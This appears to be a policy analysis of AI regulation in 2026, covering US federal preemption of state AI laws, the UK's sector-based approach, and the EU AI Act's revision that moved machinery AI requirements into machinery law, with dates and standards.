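An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Only Congress, or an agency using powers Congress has given it, can override one. The privacy group EPIC argues that agencies cannot do so either, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), and it has contested each federal move since that December. In Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft in June 2026 that would override state AI laws for three years, according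 to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the November midterm elections to leave the patchwork of state laws in place, but thought they could lead to a federal standard.

Federal pressure has had some effect even without a federal statute. Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2026), in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, attribute the rewrite of Colorado's act to complaints from the federal government and industry. *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (Goodwin, 2026) also cites the EU's delay as an influence, so federal pressure was not the only cause. In Texas, the governor wrote when signing the state's act that state agencies should protect federal funding if federal law came to forbid enforcement, according to the signed copy of the Texas Legislature's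 bill.

An override would also affect the soft law. Companies could still follow NIST's framework, but it would no longer serve as a defense in Texas, because the lawsuits it protects against could not be brought.

### Britain: five principles and no general act

The United Kingdom's general AI principles are non-binding. The government's March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, set out five: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. Regulators were to apply them using their existing powers. The government expected to introduce a statutory duty on regulators to have regard to the principles later, but Parliament has not enacted one.

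Regulators therefore add detail to the principles, much as the EBA does for a directive, but here the binding force comes from the sector's law rather than the general text. No one decides whether a sector's rules are equivalent, because there is no general duty for them to match.

In February 2024 the UK government asked regulators to publish their plans by the end of April. The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how financial firms treat customers, matched each of the government's AI principles to rules it already enforced. It matched fairness partly to its Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, planned to move many AI products out of the lowest risk class. The Bank of England's supervisory arm had already published principles on model risk for banks in 2023.

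The best evidence of results comes from hiring. In 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection authority, reported on audits of companies that supply AI recruitment tools. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed people's gender or ethnicity from their names. The office made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted or partly accepted all of them. However, this does not show how many applicants were treated better afterwards, and the audited companies had agreed to take part.

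The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, concluded in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) that large parts of the economy, including recruitment, were unregulated or only partly regulated. No single regulator supervises how employers hire. A rejected applicant may have a claim under equality law, but must usually bring it alone and without seeing the screening program's data.

Funding is another weakness. The government set aside £10 million to prepare regulators for AI, which the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called clearly insufficient in May 2024. There were problems even in finance, which has strong regulators. Firms had principles and rules but did not know how to apply them to AI. In January 2026 the Commons Treasury Committee objected to the authorities' "wait-and-see" approach and asked the Financial Conduct Authority for practical guidance by the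 end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI.

### A general act or sector regulation alone?

Hiring is the strongest argument for a general act. Employers belong to every industry, so no sector regulator is responsible for them, and the people affected have little ability to protect themselves. The AI Act, the Korean act and both versions of the Colorado law explicitly cover hiring. Colorado's exemptions for insurers and health care companies don't apply when they hire staff, presumably because insurance and health regulators have little to do with recruitment.

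For lending and medical devices, the case for sector regulation alone is much stronger. The regulators already have inspectors and can withdraw a licence or a product. They also don't need to wait for a legislature to agree on what AI is. A British bank had official principles on model risk in 2023, while a Colorado bank spent two years preparing for an act that the state legislature then repealed. Defenders of the British approach can fairly add that a general act attracts lobbying from every industry, and that the insurers' success in Colorado shows such lobbying is likely to work.

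But Britain does not rely on sector regulation alone. The recruitment audits were based on data protection law, which, like equality law, applies to every industry. A country without such laws could copy the five principles and get much less protection. The British experience supports relying on existing regulators where general law already gives them something to enforce, but it is weaker support for having no general law at all.

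Letting sector rules count towards a general act seems a sensible compromise, but it is hard to design well. Colorado's 2024 test for banks rightly focused on discrimination, but it was unclear whether a given bank would meet it. The Korean method makes it clear to companies which sector rules count, but it protects borrowers only if officials compare the laws carefully.

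## The 2026 revision of the AI Act: which rules moved to the sectors

In July 2026 the EU exempted AI in machinery, such as forklifts, presses and industrial robots, from the direct application of the AI Act's high-risk duties. The Commission must instead write corresponding rules into machinery law. Medical device makers had sought the same concession but did not get it. The Act's duties still apply to medical devices, lifts, toys and the other products in Section A of Annex I, though the Commission can limit particular duties where the sector's own law protects people equally well.

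### Why the Act needed revising so soon

The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending were due to start on 2 August 2026. In late 2025, companies still had no standard cited in the Official Journal to follow and, in some countries, no authority to ask. The standards bodies had missed their deadlines of April and August 2025. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, also lists delays by national governments in naming the authorities that would enforce the Act.

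Companies also complained about overlapping laws. Machine makers were already preparing for a new machinery regulation that applies from 20 January 2027. In the *Joint industry position cybersecurity AI related provisions*, they objected that the European Commission's work on classifying high-risk AI could still affect the machines subject to the strictest checks. They also expected the regulation's cybersecurity standards only in late 2026, too late to redesign products. The Commission gathered companies' experiences of the AI Act through a public consultation, a panel of small firms and a "reality check" with businesses.

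On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the proposal, the high-risk duties would have started once harmonised standards were available, as Niestadt explained in *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They would have started no later than 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products.

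Under this plan, a binding duty would have begun once voluntary standards were available. Companies would not have had to comply before they knew how. But they would have found it harder to plan, and the standards committees, where many experts work for industry, would have gained some control over when the law took effect. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates.

### How machinery became the exception

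The Commission's proposal contained no changes to machinery law, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026). The British government wrote the memorandum because EU machinery law applies in Northern Ireland.

Parliament introduced the idea of moving product laws out of the Act's direct reach in its negotiating position, which it adopted on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45. Its press release, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, said that the Act's obligations could be less stringent for products that sector laws already covered. Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* reported that Parliament wanted to delete Section A and move all its laws to Section B. The Council resisted because it was concerned that sector laws do not adequately protect people against AI risks,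 according to Matheson's *EU Legislators Reach Agreement on AI Digital Omnibus Regulation*.

Talks on 28 April failed after 12 hours. According to Conventus Law, the institutions had already agreed on the new dates but were divided over how the Act should fit with product law. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, had reservations about his own side's position. Casovan, in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, quotes his warning that shifting AI regulation to sector law could prove "deregulatory rather than simplifying".

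Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the committee working on the AI standards, hoped legislators would not change the structure of the high-risk rules, because that would invalidate some of the foundations of its work. Parliament's plan might therefore have delayed the standards further, although their lateness was a main reason for revising the Act.

Both sides were short of time, because without a new law the high-risk duties would have started on 2 August with the standards still missing. On 7 May, after nine more hours of talks, the negotiators agreed to move only machinery to the sector rules. Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* called this a key demand from Germany. Arba Kokalari, Parliament's other lead negotiator, said that Parliament had wanted to move 12 laws and the Council had accepted only one. She denied that the change was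 a concession to Germany alone, saying that many European companies had complained.

The recitals justify the exception by "the specific nature of machinery", but they do not explain why lifts or pressure equipment are different. One possible reason is that the machinery regulation is more recent, dating from 2023, while the lift directive dates from 2014. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a note by the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, points out that the regulation already deals with software, autonomous systems and AI. But German pressure probably explains the exception better than any legal difference.

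Parliament approved the final text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, up from 23 in March. The Council approved it on 29 June. Regulation 2026/1744 is dated 8 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun.

### How machinery law takes over the AI requirements

The European Union deleted machinery from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I and added the 2023 machinery regulation to Section B. The Act still determines which AI in machines is high-risk, but its duties on matters such as data, records and human oversight no longer apply directly to that AI.

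The Commission must use delegated acts, which are binding measures that supplement or amend details of an EU law, to add the relevant AI rules to the machinery regulation's list of health and safety requirements. It must draw on the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which range from risk management to cybersecurity, and on its provisions on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The delegated acts need to reflect only those that are relevant to machinery. They must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's own duties begin for other products. Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act within two months, or four if either asks for more time.

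For machinery, the Commission has a deadline and must ensure a level of protection "consistent with" the AI Act. This is a stronger guarantee than the other Section B laws contain. For cars, the Commission only has to take the AI Act's requirements into account whenever it writes rules on AI safety components. The revision added the same clause to seven more articles of the civil aviation regulation.

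The Commission still has some discretion over the content of the rules. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade expects that the Commission might not repeat an AI Act requirement where machinery law already addresses the same risk. Leaving it out is reasonable if the two rules have the same effect, but someone has to compare them carefully.

Some protections may be lost because the legislators directed the Commission to add requirements on health and safety, whereas the AI Act also protects fundamental rights. A camera system that brakes reliably but also records how often each driver rests could be safe and still intrusive, and the driver would have to rely on data protection law. The list of provisions to transfer also omits Article 26, which requires employers to monitor high-risk AI and tell workers about it before using it. General workplace safety law still requires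 employers to inform workers about the risks of their equipment.

Until machinery law has its own standards on AI, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act. A system that follows them is presumed to meet the machinery regulation's requirements for high-risk AI. This presumption has little effect at present, because the Commission has not yet added the requirements that correspond to those in the AI Act. It should become useful in 2028 if enough of the standards are ready by then.

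### A forklift's collision detector before, during and after the change

*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), written for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), describes a forklift whose AI should detect an imminent collision and brake. A worker steps out from behind a stack of boxes, the AI fails to recognise the worker as a person, and the driver has to stop the truck. Afterwards nobody can tell whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system failed.

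Suppose a company makes such a detector and sells it to forklift makers. The detector is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injuries. To be high-risk, it must also appear on the machinery regulation's list of products that normally need an outside check.

Part A of that list includes safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour", and a notified body must always examine these. A detector that keeps learning in the warehouse clearly qualifies. One that stopped learning after the company trained it might not, but it would probably fall under Part B as a protective device that detects people. The company could then assess it without a notified body if it followed harmonised standards covering the requirements. Both detectors are high-risk under the AI Act, because its test includes products whose makers can avoid the outside check by following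 standards.

| | Under the 2024 text, from August 2027 | Until August 2028 | From August 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of AI requirements | The AI Act | No full equivalent to the AI Act's rules | New requirements in machinery law |
| Training data | Must represent the people and places where the detector will work | Only the general duty to make a safe product | Rules reflecting the AI Act's |
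| Records of a failure | Automatic logs | From January 2027, limited records for self-evolving systems | Rules reflecting the AI Act's |
| Check before sale | One procedure covering both laws | Machinery law only | Machinery law, with the new AI requirements |
| Employer's duties | Monitor the detector and tell workers about it | General workplace safety law | General workplace safety law |

The first column describes a plan that never took effect. The company would have had to check, for instance, whether its training images included people in dark clothing, crouching people, and badly lit aisles. It would also have had to state the detector's accuracy, and its logs could have helped investigators find out why the brake did not engage.

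During the transition, the company must still assess the detector's hazards under machinery law, and a detector that regularly misses people in dark clothing is not safe. But no rule requires the company to examine its training data for this problem. It can choose to follow the AI Act's requirements early. A new Article 60a also lets member states allow real-world tests of such products, so the company could try the detector in a working warehouse if its government has adopted a framework for these tests.

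From August 2028 the company should need to follow only one list of requirements, the one in machinery law. The Commission has yet to adopt the delegated acts that will determine how closely that list resembles the first column.

### Does the transfer leave a legal gap?

Ståhl and Romani argue that the revision leaves a gap in protection. They point out that the AI Act's duties on data, bias, cybersecurity and quality management no longer apply to AI safety components in machines, and that the replacement may not come until August 2028. They argue that the AI Act's standards cannot fill the gap, because a standard can explain how to meet a legal requirement but "cannot create a protection that the legislation itself does not guarantee".

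During the transition, a detector company can ignore the AI standards without breaking any AI-specific law. But the AI Act's duties for products had not started to apply when legislators moved machinery out of Section A, and the revision postponed them to August 2028 for every product that remained there. Lifts are still in Section A, so a lift's door camera is not subject to those duties until then either.

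If the Commission were late, the serious gap would begin after that date, when the lift company would have to meet the full set of AI duties and the forklift supplier only the older machinery rules. The uncertainty is already a problem for machine makers, who do not know exactly what the Commission will ask of them, while lift companies can prepare for requirements they can already read.

Ståhl and Romani also write that the machinery regulation contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations. This is broadly correct, but the regulation does place some requirements on AI. From January 2027, self-evolving control systems must be able to record data about their safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. These records are only for showing an authority that the machine complies, so they may not help a driver or safety representative who wants to know why a brake failed.

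DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement by the digital industry's trade association, welcomed the transfer as the end of "double conformity assessment". More than 50 associations had signed DIGITALEUROPE's letter asking for changes. The statement put the saving for a typical small or medium-sized firm at up to €600,000 in the first year. This is an industry estimate, based on a report by the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, and should be treated with caution. The 2024 text already merged the two checks into one procedure and let firms keep one technical file. Much of the work will also return in 2028, when machinery law is due to cover the same subjects.

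The more convincing argument for the transfer is that it will give engineers and inspectors a single text written for machines. The Commission can specify what "sufficiently representative" data means for equipment that works near people, whereas the AI Act has to use the same words for forklifts and exam software. EUROGIP also sees the change as a reorganisation of the duties and adds that its effect depends on the delegated acts.

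The change may affect few products at first. After meetings with manufacturers, the British government concluded that relatively few machines currently meet the high-risk threshold, though it expects the number to grow. Few firms therefore save money now and few workers depend on such systems, which weakens both sides' claims about the immediate effect. The Commission also has a chance to write the rules before the technology is common.

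According to Ståhl and Romani, the Commission had begun work on the machinery rules by August 2026. It appears to have published no draft by early December.

### Other products: limiting duties one at a time

For products that stay in Section A, all the AI Act's high-risk duties apply by default, but the new Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit particular ones. It may do so only where a Section A law gives equal or higher protection of health, safety or fundamental rights, and the limitation does not lower the AI Act's overall level of protection. A delegated act must then specify which AI systems benefit, which duty it limits, how far and on what conditions.

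For the lift company, the Commission would compare the AI Act with the lift directive duty by duty. The directive already requires manufacturers to deal with the hazards of moving doors, so the Commission might relax part of the AI Act's duty on risk management. Relaxing the duty on training data would be harder, because the directive has no comparable rule. As in South Korea, companies would know in advance which sector rules counted.

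The power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. It does not cover serious incident reporting, the duties of organisations that use high-risk AI, or the fundamental rights assessment.

The Commission must adopt these acts by 2 August 2027, a year before the duties for products begin. The published law requires delegated acts, although the Council's statement on the final vote, in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, says the Commission will use implementing acts. The difference matters because Parliament or the Council can veto a delegated act. Here they have three months to object, and can extend this by another three.

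The method in Article 2(13) is safer than the one used for machinery, although it saves companies less. If the Commission is late with the acts for lifts and toys, manufacturers may have to do some work twice, but the AI Act's protection remains. A delay in the machinery rules would leave workers without protection that the Act would otherwise have given them. Article 2(13) gave device makers much less than they wanted, so they are still seeking a move to Section B through the reform of device law.

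For cybersecurity, and only there, the legislators themselves recognised another law, the Cyber Resilience Act. It sets security rules for products with digital elements. If a high-risk AI system meets that law's essential requirements and the product's declaration of conformity shows this, the system counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The Cyber Resilience Act already contained this rule, and the revision repeats it in the AI Act so that companies can find it more easily.

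### Which components still count as safety components

Both methods depend on what counts as a safety component, because an AI component outside the definition is not high-risk on the product route. The 2024 text did not define the "safety function" that such a component performs. The revised text defines it by the component's intended purpose, which must be to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property.

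AI used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control is not a safety component. A program that plans a forklift's routes to save battery power therefore does not qualify. But a component whose failure would endanger health and safety qualifies whatever its purpose. If the same program also set the forklift's maximum cornering speed, it would probably qualify.

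A device that only beeps when someone is near the forklift is a harder case. Its provider could market it as driver assistance and argue that the driver remains in charge. But drivers may come to rely on the beep, and a failure to beep could then be dangerous. Because the provider determines the intended purpose, it has an incentive to understate the product's role in safety. The rule on dangerous failures limits this, provided that authorities consider how people use the device as well as how the provider describes it.

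Ståhl and Romani worry that a further narrowing could exclude AI-supported braking. The adopted text does not exclude it, because such a system is meant to prevent injuries and can cause them if it fails.

The revision also narrows the product route to high-risk status. If radio equipment needs an outside check only because it might interfere with other signals, that check no longer makes the AI inside it high-risk. The European Commission's *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines for high-risk AI systems* says that the draft classification guidelines already take the changes to this part of the Act into account. The first part of the guidelines covers AI in products, including machinery, according to ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*.

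### The new dates

| Date | What starts or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that creates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without consent; marking of AI content by systems on the market before August 2026 |
| 1 August 2027 | Commission guidelines on combining AI Act duties with those in Section A laws |
| 2 August 2027 | Delegated acts under Article 2(13); at least one regulatory sandbox available to each member state |
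| 2 September 2027 | Commission guidance on monitoring high-risk AI after sale |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in Section A products; AI requirements in machinery law |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

The guidelines due on 1 August 2027 must explain how to use the 2024 clauses that let manufacturers combine risk management, quality systems and other procedures. They could reduce duplication without changing any duty, and companies would then have a year to apply them. But the delegated acts under Article 2(13) are due a day later, so if the Commission uses all the time it has, the guidelines could need updating almost immediately.

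The revision also turned one planned binding text into soft law. Under the 2024 Act, the Commission was to adopt a compulsory template for companies' plans to monitor high-risk AI after sale. It will now publish guidance with a voluntary template. Companies can adapt their plans to their own products, which helps manufacturers with existing monitoring systems, but authorities may find the plans harder to compare.

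The transitional rule that could let a bank keep running an older mortgage program also applies to products, and according to the recitals, it covers every unit of a product model. If a lift company lawfully sells one unit of its door camera before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling the same design after that date without meeting the high-risk duties. Buyers could therefore receive new cameras in 2030 that nobody has checked against the AI Act.

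The postponement has also been criticized by people who consider the AI Act too demanding. Among them is Raposo (2026), who in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly gave the EU more time. That is fair for hiring and lending, where the main duties remain and start 16 months later, but less fair for machinery, where the legislators moved the requirements to a different law.

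### The first AI standard and those still missing

The extra time helps companies only if the standards arrive. The first, EN 18286, sets out how providers of AI systems should manage quality. The standards bodies adopted it in July 2026. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, and the presumption of conformity began that day.

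CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286 as a standard that is not specific to any sector. A toymaker and a software firm can both use it, but it does not cover how to test their products. Using it also does not allow self-assessment for toys with high-risk AI, because it covers the company's quality management and not the requirements for the AI system itself.

The other standards for high-risk AI are still missing. The European Parliament reported that by October 2026 the Commission had not even requested standards for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The Commission refers the makers of these models to a voluntary code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

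The revision also requires the Commission to ask the standards bodies, "without undue delay", for standards or other technical documents that help companies comply with the AI Act and an Annex I product law together. The official text adds this duty to the existing paragraph on standards, which settles Osborne Clarke's question about whether it replaced that paragraph. The duty covers all of Annex I, so the joint documents could also help machine makers.

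A good joint standard could set out how the lift company should test its door camera and the door itself in one series of trials, with one set of records. But according to the recitals, the joint documents should build on standards that the Commission has already cited under both laws, and it has cited only one under the AI Act. New harmonised standards take six years on average, so many of the joint ones may not be ready by August 2028.
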